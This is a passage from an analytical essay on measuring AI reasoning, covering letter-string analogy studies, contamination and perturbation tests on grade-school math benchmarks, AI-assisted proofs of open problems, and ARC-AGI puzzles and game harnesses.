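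Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that this is what analogy is for. They have a point, and the human participants also had help, since they could consult a printed alphabet as often as they liked. If the construct is the ability to find a pattern and carry it over, it is reasonable to let a tool look up positions. Lewis and Mitchell, however, altered the alphabet to test whether a model can apply the idea of "next" to an order it has never seen. For that construct, the code does part of what the test was meant to measure.

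The comprehension checks make the counting explanation less convincing for one-place steps. GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter when asked, but it often failed to recognise from an example that "next" was the relevant relation, and recognising a relation is close to the centre of analogical reasoning. The checks don't show that it was incapable of this, because it had to recognise and apply the relation without writing anything down. Counting is a better explanation for two-place steps. Of ten problems that required extending a sequence by a two-place step, GPT-4 with code got nine wrong because it assumed the step was one place instead of measuring it with the code. It measured the step in the tenth problem and got it right.

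Trouble with counting also doesn't explain some of the remaining errors. According to the preprint, GPT-4 with code got 50 of 120 problems wrong, including all 20 that asked it to correct a letter that was out of place and 14 of the 20 that asked it to sort. Both tasks are easy for a solver that has the letters' positions and has recognized the intended rule. However, 22 of these 34 wrong answers followed another valid rule, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting, so the scoring understates how often GPT-4 found a real pattern.

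Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 and people on digit matrices, which are grids of numbers with one cell missing. These problems, which Webb, Holyoak and Lu invented for their original study, don't require counting positions in a new alphabet. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could locate the empty cell in all nine positions on a simple grid, so it seems to have understood the format. The change may have introduced a different auxiliary demand, since a model trained to continue text might find it easier to fill a gap at the end, but Lewis and Mitchell didn't test that explanation.

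### Children and newer models

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) compared four models from 2024 with 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine. Each person and model attempted five short problems in the Latin alphabet, then the same five in the Greek alphabet and in a list of symbols such as * @ % !. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

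| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children in the Latin alphabet and much worse with symbols. The change of alphabet made no significant difference to the children, even though they can't have had much practice with a list of symbols the researchers made up.

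Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models to name the letters or symbols one and two places before and after a given one. Llama did this well in Latin and Greek but not with symbols, the same pattern as in its analogy scores. It may therefore have failed the symbol analogies because it couldn't find positions in the list. Claude did well in all three alphabets, but its analogy score fell by 22 percentage points between Latin and symbols, so difficulty finding positions doesn't seem to explain its failures.

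The comparison with children isn't entirely fair. The models had to answer in at most ten tokens, which left no room to write out steps. They were also more likely than people to give literal answers, such as changing gh to gc because ab had become ac. If these counted as correct, GPT-4o's average over the three alphabets would rise from 65% to 78%, above the children's 66%, but many of the models' other errors would remain.

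de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the original 2023 tests on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model. It reproduced the main results for digit matrices and stories, but it didn't beat people on letter strings. GPT-3's advantage over undergraduates on these problems is therefore not something that every capable language model shares. Since Mixtral took the original letter strings, its result can't show whether counting explains the failures on altered ones.

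Small models can have trouble even with the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and a Gemma model on three-letter strings. After two examples, both had largely mastered replacing the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet, but replacing the first letter with the previous one was harder. Gemma copied the unchanged last letter correctly every time but got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, so the problem was evidently not in identifying which letters to leave alone. Text usually gives the alphabet in forward order, which may be why "previous" is harder for models than "next".

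The evidence favours the critics on the original claim that GPT-3 had a "very general" capacity, because small changes to the problems made it fail but hardly affected people. The reply doesn't support that claim, since it tested GPT-4 with a tool that GPT-3 didn't have. But the critics' results don't show that GPT-4 could only retrieve familiar patterns. With code, it solved most problems in an alphabet it had never seen, and it could usually explain the rule.

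None of these studies tested a reasoning model on the altered letter strings. Writing out steps helped GPT-4 somewhat, and using code helped it a great deal. Leading models of late 2026 routinely do both, so they can probably solve most of these problems. Success would support a claim about the model with its tools. To test how well the model alone handles an unfamiliar letter order, researchers could turn off the code tool and print each letter's position beside it. If accuracy then rose to the human level, difficulty with counting would be a good explanation for the earlier failures.

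## Mathematics, from school problems to open problems

A school arithmetic problem is easy to mark because, unlike a letter-string analogy, it normally has only one reasonable answer. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one, James writes a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that even the largest language models of the time couldn't score highly on these simple problems.

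By June 2024, the best models scored over 95%. But the problems and their solutions had been public for more than two years, so contamination might explain part of those scores.

### New problems of the same difficulty

To find out, the company Scale AI had people write a new set of problems, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if their answer didn't match it. From the remaining problems, the researchers picked 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. They kept the set private so that it wouldn't end up in training data.

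Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. They asked 19 people to pick out the one new problem from sets of five, and these people were right 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people solved slightly more new problems than old ones in 15 minutes, 4.36 on average against 4.07. Two early models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

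Among the newer models, the largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 percentage points. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models had a gap, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had almost none. Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of its problems.

A simple calculation helps in reading these gaps. Suppose a model can work out a share s of the problems, and has also memorised the answers to a share m of the old ones, easy and hard alike. Recall helps only with problems that the model would otherwise get wrong, so

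score on old problems = s + m(1 − s)

and the gap between old and new problems is m(1 − s). If s is 50%, a gap of 6 points means that the model has memorised 12% of the old answers. If s is 95%, a model that has memorised every answer still has a gap of only 5 points. The small gaps of the leading models therefore don't show that their training data was clean. They do show that contamination hardly matters for this particular conclusion, because a model that solves nearly all the new problems can do school arithmetic whatever else it has stored.

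Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation. For each model, they computed the average log probability per character of the GSM8K test text,

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where c is the number of characters and the x's are the tokens. A model tends to give higher probabilities to text it was trained on. Models with higher values also tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large gap found the test text fairly improbable. It had learned from a second model that scored individual solution steps, which may have passed on information about GSM8K solutions without the problems themselves. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data and almost no gap. Developers can also inflate a score without any leak, for example by collecting training problems similar to the benchmark's or by releasing whichever version of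 a model scores best on it.

### Old problems with new details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, with blanks for names and numbers and rules that kept the answers sensible, and filled in each template 50 times. Unlike addition in base 9, the new versions keep the usual conventions, so a model that can solve the original should usually be able to solve them too.

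In a harder variant, the researchers added two clauses that required extra work, such as a discount on phone bills over $10. In another variant, they added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

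The table shows accuracy for some of the 25 models. The last two are early reasoning models.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
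| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models can't reason logically and instead try to copy reasoning steps from their training data. As evidence, they cited the drop in scores when names and numbers were changed, the spread of scores across the 50 versions of the test, and the much larger drop when irrelevant clauses were added.

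### How much of the drop is real

The spread of scores is weak evidence. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov pointed out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that some spread is expected by chance. If a model answers each of 100 questions correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of its score is √(100 × p × (1 − p)). For p = 0.8 that is 4 questions, so scores from 72 to 88 would be unremarkable. The models' scores varied somewhat less than this.

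Ivanova and colleagues found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse with new names and numbers, and one did significantly better. The combined results for all the models were weak evidence of a decline. The new problems may also have been harder. In one template, the original problem had 62 toys in total, but the new versions had between 100 and 500. The researchers used Phi-3.5-mini's measured accuracy at addition to estimate that larger numbers would lower its score on this template by 4.5 points, even if it always chose the right operations. Its score on the whole test fell by 5.9 points.

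Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their declines are not significant under these assumptions, but rejected the assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a problem should solve every version of it, so any variation caused by changing names is a bad sign. They conceded that people also make mistakes, but said this happens very rarely on problems this simple. They gave no human data for this claim, and GSM1k gives a reason to doubt it. When Zhang and colleagues had a second person solve each of 2,108 newly written problems, only 1,419 passed. Some of the rest were probably badly written, but people don't seem to agree on the answers to school problems as reliably as the argument requires.

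In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the open models, using a method that accounts for some templates being harder than others. Eight models' scores changed significantly. The new problems contained larger numbers overall, and after adjusting for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write code to do the arithmetic, and a small Gemma model improved when it had to list the given quantities first. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only two models for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns.

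A comparison with only 100 original problems can miss a decline of several points, so a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a drop. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested newer models on GSM-Symbolic and again found that all of them scored lower than on GSM8K. The drop from changing names and numbers is probably real for some models, but it is small and has several causes.

### What a small drop and a collapse imply

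If a model's score falls from 87% to 79% when the numbers in the problems change, the original score was somewhat too high. But the model still solves most of the changed problems, whose answers it can't have stored. Without a general method for such problems, its score should have fallen much further.

Llama3-8b-instruct lost no accuracy when the names and numbers changed, but adding an irrelevant clause took its accuracy below 19%. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the decline after irrelevant clauses was significant for every model. Arithmetic slips can't explain it, since ignoring a clause adds no arithmetic. Recall of stored answers can't either, because the same model had solved problems with new numbers. A better explanation is that it had learned to turn every number in a problem into an operation. That shortcut works on ordinary school problems, where nearly every number matters,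 so it looks like understanding until a problem includes an irrelevant number.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) identified four stages in how language models process word problems: representing the kind of problem, choosing the operations, matching numbers to them, and calculating. An irrelevant clause disrupted the choice of operations. That is a failure of reasoning on any reasonable definition, but it occurs in one part of a problem-solving method, which is evidence that the models do more than look up answers.

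The lower scores after adding two relevant clauses need a different interpretation, because those problems are harder for anyone. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 97.1% of the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers to these problems were right. At that rate, a solution with six calculations would be right about 84% of the time (0.971⁶), yet the model scored 41.8%. So its wrong answers came mostly from choosing the wrong calculations, but a child who can manage three steps and gets lost after five makes the same kind of mistake.

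### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test of irrelevant clauses with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's team worked, hadn't released the original clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. On all 945 usable problems, the results were close to the original ones. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the new clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points for all three models, too little to distinguish from zero.

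The post concludes that the models had reasonably guessed that the extra information was there for a purpose. This is convincing for some of the clauses that GPT-5.5 rejected, such as one stating that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed to be worth two points instead of three. It is less convincing for small fruit, because a question about how many kiwis Oliver has gives no reason to leave out the small ones.

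The filter may have kept mainly the clauses that language models find easy to ignore, because a language model decided which clauses were irrelevant, and making that decision is most of what the test measures. A second model used as a judge reduces this concern, since it kept 36% of the problems instead of 12% and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Human judges, and human scores on the same problems, would address it better.

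The improvement doesn't extend to every reasoning model. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant information to problems in Bengali, and reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points. The best of them, Qwen 3-8B, is small by current standards. Large models can probably now ignore an irrelevant clause as a careful reader would, at least in English, and the collapse of 2024 is no longer evidence about them.

### Problems that nobody had solved

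A new school problem resembles thousands of published ones, so a model might solve it by following familiar steps. An open research problem has no published solution to follow, but researchers have to check that it really is open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had found solutions that already existed. Finding them is useful, but it is evidence that the model can search well rather than that it can prove new results.

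Someone also has to check the answers, which can take experts months in research mathematics. Many AI proofs now come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. Mathematicians then mainly have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the one they want proved.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős in combinatorial geometry. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 in its general form. The conjecture said that if a function built from polynomials moves points around in space without flattening or folding the space near any point, another polynomial function can always undo it. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains that a function can't be undone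 if it moves two points to the same place, so one such function that met the conjecture's condition was enough to refute it. The counterexample fitted in a single post on X and leaves the two-dimensional version of the conjecture open.

OpenAI published ten more results in August, in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity. According to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an unreleased model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean versions.

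On October 6, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians saw as a step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis. AI helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems between September and late November, according to *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

On November 20, after about six weeks of work with Claude, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that by the next day, independent specialists had compiled all 175,187 files, run several separately written checking programs, and confirmed that the proof used no extra assumptions and proved the right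 statement.

On December 2, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space of a standard kind must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. The solution is a counterexample, which shows that the answer is no. According to Chip's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026), it starts with operators on finite-dimensional spaces that send every point to zero if applied enough times. The construction joins these into larger and larger spaces, with small adjustments, and takes the limit. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch, and the proof passed three independent checkers (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*,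 2026).

### What a new proof is evidence of

As far as anyone knows, nobody had thought of these proofs in advance, so a store of human answers like the one in Block's machine can't explain them. Luck isn't a plausible explanation either, since a proof that passes a checker has to be right at every step. The results are new mathematics, and the systems that produced them have some capacity for proof.

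Counterexamples are weaker evidence than long proofs. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg as saying that the Jacobian counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", because there are a lot of polynomials and machines are good at checking them. His objection is partly right, since a blind search could in principle produce the same formula. But mathematicians have had fast computers for decades without finding one, so the model must have been searching in a good place. The objection doesn't apply to the invariant subspace problem, where the operator is infinite and showing that it works takes a real argument.

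It also matters whether the capacity belongs to the model alone or to the model working with people and tools. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that Alpöge directed the work towards a promising approach and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. That proof is evidence about Claude working with an expert and a proof checker. The invariant subspace result is stronger evidence about the model alone, because Anthropic credits the argument to the model and says that its researchers read and confirmed the paper and improved its presentation.

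### How evenly the successes are spread

A list of successes doesn't show how wide a range of problems a model can solve. After OpenAI's August release, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. Ten solutions from 20 attempts would suggest a much broader ability than ten from 2,000.

Even a published success rate would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it. A problem can stay open for decades because it defeated many experts or because few people tried it. A model's failures on open problems are also weak evidence against its ability, since no human mathematician has solved them either. Comparing results across fields would be more useful. If nearly all the successes came from a few areas, or from problems that can be solved by long calculations, they would be evidence of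 a narrower capacity than "mathematical research".

First Proof, a test organised by mathematicians, avoids some of these difficulties. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026), several AI systems attempted ten problems from the contributors' own research, in a broad range of fields. The organisers provide the human solutions, the AI solutions and the referees' reports. The problems are known to be solvable because humans have solved them, and the set is fixed, so failures are counted as well as successes. Ten problems are too few to compare fields, but the same design would work with several hundred.

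A person who proves a famous theorem can usually also explain the proof, teach the subject and recognise bad arguments in it, but a model that proves one may lack some of these other abilities. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the abilities needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. This is a guess that has to be checked with other tests.

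### Recombining known techniques

Mathematicians who analyzed OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis found many familiar ideas in it. The Hindustan Times quotes Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford as saying that the proof uses things people "had toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reports a smaller case from 2025, in which GPT-5 solved an open problem with techniques from a different part of algebraic geometry.

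Mathematicians don't hold it against one another when a proof combines existing ideas, so a model's use of human ideas is not enough reason to dismiss such proofs as reproduction on a larger scale. Terence Tao said that solving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had connected. He treated the connection as an achievement in its own right. If finding one shows ability in a person, a model that finds one can't be said to lack that ability just because it learned the underlying ideas from text, since people learn most of their techniques that way too.

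A mathematician who joins two distant fields has usually had to master both, which few people have time to do. A model has been trained on text from nearly every field and can quickly try many combinations. It may therefore need less insight than a person to reach the same proof, so the proof is weaker evidence that the model would find a good idea where no existing technique applies. These results are still evidence of a capacity for proof, but they give less support to the claim that models can invent new concepts, which is a different construct.

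The Riemann proof might support that stronger claim, since Keating's first impression was that it uses something completely different. But Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of its arguments, and other mathematicians are still trying to turn the code into readable explanations. If they find a concept in it that no earlier work contains, that would support the claim better than any benchmark score could.

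## Grid puzzles and games made to be new

A model that proves a theorem can draw on most of what mathematicians have published, so the proof doesn't show how well the model would do at a task it wasn't prepared for. Chollet made a similar objection to most AI tests in the 2019 paper that introduced ARC, arguing that developers can make a system skilled at a task by supplying enough knowledge or practice.

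Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems end up equally good at a range of tasks, the more intelligent is the one that started with less relevant knowledge and needed less experience. To measure this, a tester needs tasks that neither prior knowledge nor practice helps with. Every test requires some prior knowledge, so Chollet allowed a short list of assumptions about objects, small numbers and simple geometry, close to those people are born with. The ARC puzzles use coloured grids, so language and factual knowledge are of little help.

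*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a puzzle in which every grid has three rows of three cells, with one grey cell in each row. The solver sees a few of these grids, each beside a second grid in which every row has a single colour. The rule changes from one puzzle to the next, and in this one the position of the grey cell determines the colour of its row. Suppose the examples show that a grey cell on the left makes the row red, one in the middle makes it yellow and one on the right makes it green. If the grey cells in the test grid are on the right, on the left and in the middle, from top to bottom, the rows of the solution are green, red and yellow.

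*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees with Chollet that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical concern, that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. That would be construct underrepresentation, and the history of ARC scores gives some reason to take the concern seriously.

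### From puzzles to games

The best program in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best entry solved 53.5%. Late that year, on a different set of 100 puzzles, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on its low setting and 88% on its high one.

Both scores were above the human average of 64% that LeGris and colleagues (2025) found on a somewhat easier public set.

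Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids, but its puzzles combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the solver must work out. They take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals. The foundation tested them on more than 400 untrained people to make sure people could solve each one. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored 3%. ARC Prize reported a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 that December, and by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

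ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In one game, one action turns a container and another pours paint, and the player has to discover that the aim is to copy a picture in the corner. The change was meant to test exploring, choosing a goal and planning, none of which a fixed puzzle requires.

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports testing candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered including a game only if at least two of them finished it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve all of them.

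The scores also measure efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, then

level score = (h ÷ a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count as actions.

At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. The foundation stops a model after roughly five times the human number of actions, so a completed level earns at least about 4% of its possible score. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% in total, so it completed at most about an eighth of the levels, counted by weight. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives an earlier figure of 0.25% for the same model. The difference is probably due to a change in the human baseline, which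 was then the second-best of ten players and is now the median of those who completed the level.

### Which score belongs to the model

The table shows scores on the foundation's semi-private games. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The adapted harness uses memory features that the model's developer provides.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
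|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Mowshowitz reported the 79% for Fable 5.2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives 81.2% in an account of the foundation's December results.

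OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains much of the gap between the two harnesses. The standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest moves instead of deleting them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same scale.

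A person who lost all memory of their own thinking after each move would also play badly, but that wouldn't show that they were slow to learn. Keeping useful notes is an auxiliary demand, since a player could be good at discovering rules and bad at writing reminders. It also meets Millière and Rathkopf's requirement that removing the demand should raise the score. Even with reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Astra rose from 35.2% to 96.7% in the adapted harness, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

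Both scores describe a model in a harness, because no model can play without one. The 100% score is the better evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The 70.3% score shows how well it does when it must decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the standard harness by arguing that a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions, and that a shared interface makes comparisons fair. But the comparisons are less fair if developers have trained their models to rely on different kinds of memory.

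A harness can also supply too much of the solution. To make this point, the foundation released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, which is Block's table on a small scale. Researchers at Duke University built another after seeing a few of the games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The strategies the researchers had put into the harness helped with only the first, so the 97.1% was partly due to their work.

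In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet draws the line between general settings open to every customer and harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. This line is sensible because players use memory in any game, whereas a hint about these particular games replaces part of what the test should measure.

Tools for writing code fall somewhere in between. In one experiment, Astra wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and predicting the paths of moving guards. The human testers had no such tools. As with GPT-4's letter strings, the result supports a claim about the model with its tools.

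### Checking the rule behind the answer

A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined the rules themselves, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler problems built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had found GPT-4 far behind people on the same set.

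Beger's team gave three reasoning models each problem as text, with numbers standing for colours, or as an image. The models had to return the finished grid and a written rule. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which people saw images, drew their grids with an editing tool and explained their correct solutions.

The researchers sorted the rules into three groups: those that used the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit them. One person classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed the doubtful cases. When four of the researchers separately judged 192 rules, pairs agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

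In one problem, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 found this rule, but Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour number and removed the first two. Its rule fitted all the examples but relied on colour numbers that the designers had assigned arbitrarily, and it gave the wrong grid on the test.

The table gives the results for models that could also run code. The second column of figures gives shares of the correct text answers.

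| Model | Correct grid from text | Rule unintended or wrong | Correct grid from image | Intended rule from image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People got 73% of the grids right and gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 7% of those correct answers. With text, o3 matched people's accuracy but relied more often on rules the designers hadn't intended. With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and understated it with images.

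The comparison with people has two weaknesses. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those were unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. People also saw colours where the models saw numbers. Numbers have an order that colours lack, and people given only the numbers might use that order too, but nobody has tested this.

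A few examples usually fit several rules, and an unintended rule is a problem only if it fails on new grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open-weight model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

The model had probably found the rule for some puzzles and could apply it reliably. If it had a 63.5% chance on every grid, independently, it would solve all ten only about 1% of the time (0.635¹⁰), so its successes must have clustered. It did best on finding the centre of something and worst on counting and on telling same from different. Mondorf and colleagues found that puzzles were grouped inside the models more by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than by the concepts ConceptARC's designers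 intended. The models seem to form general categories that differ from the designers' own.

*PotARCin* applies the potemkin test to the original ARC puzzles. Besides solving a puzzle, a model must write a program for its rule, judge examples, create a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. The three proprietary models, from early 2026, solved 84% to 89% of the public puzzles. But the five models tested each passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58% of the public puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new ones.

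Requiring a pass every time is a strict standard, as it was in the original potemkin study. The study ran most models on low reasoning settings, and nobody measured how often people pass all five. Beger and colleagues also report that when a model wrote a correct program and then got another test wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. A low figure is almost guaranteed, because an answer that breaks the rule will usually disagree with a program that follows it. The useful finding is that models failed other tests after writing a correct program, since a model that can write the rule down has evidently found it.

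### New to whom?

Whether a puzzle is new depends on what the taker has already seen. The foundation kept its test puzzles private, which prevents a model from memorising the answers but doesn't stop a developer from generating millions of similar puzzles and training on the solutions. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor ARC.

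A very small model gives better evidence of how much such practice can raise scores. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data alone in about four hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of a public ARC-AGI-1 set with two attempts per puzzle, close to what the o3 preview had scored on a different set at its low setting. It scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. A system that can do nothing except ARC puzzles can therefore get a score that many people took as a sign of general reasoning. This means the score alone can't support a claim about general intelligence, though it doesn't show how o3 got its own score.

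ARC-AGI-3 has stronger protection. Only 25 of its games are public, and the private ones mostly use different mechanics. The designers also rejected a game if one short program could solve both it and another game. In May 2026, the games seemed new to the models. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 kept mistaking them for Tetris, Breakout and other familiar games, and wasted moves playing by the wrong rules.

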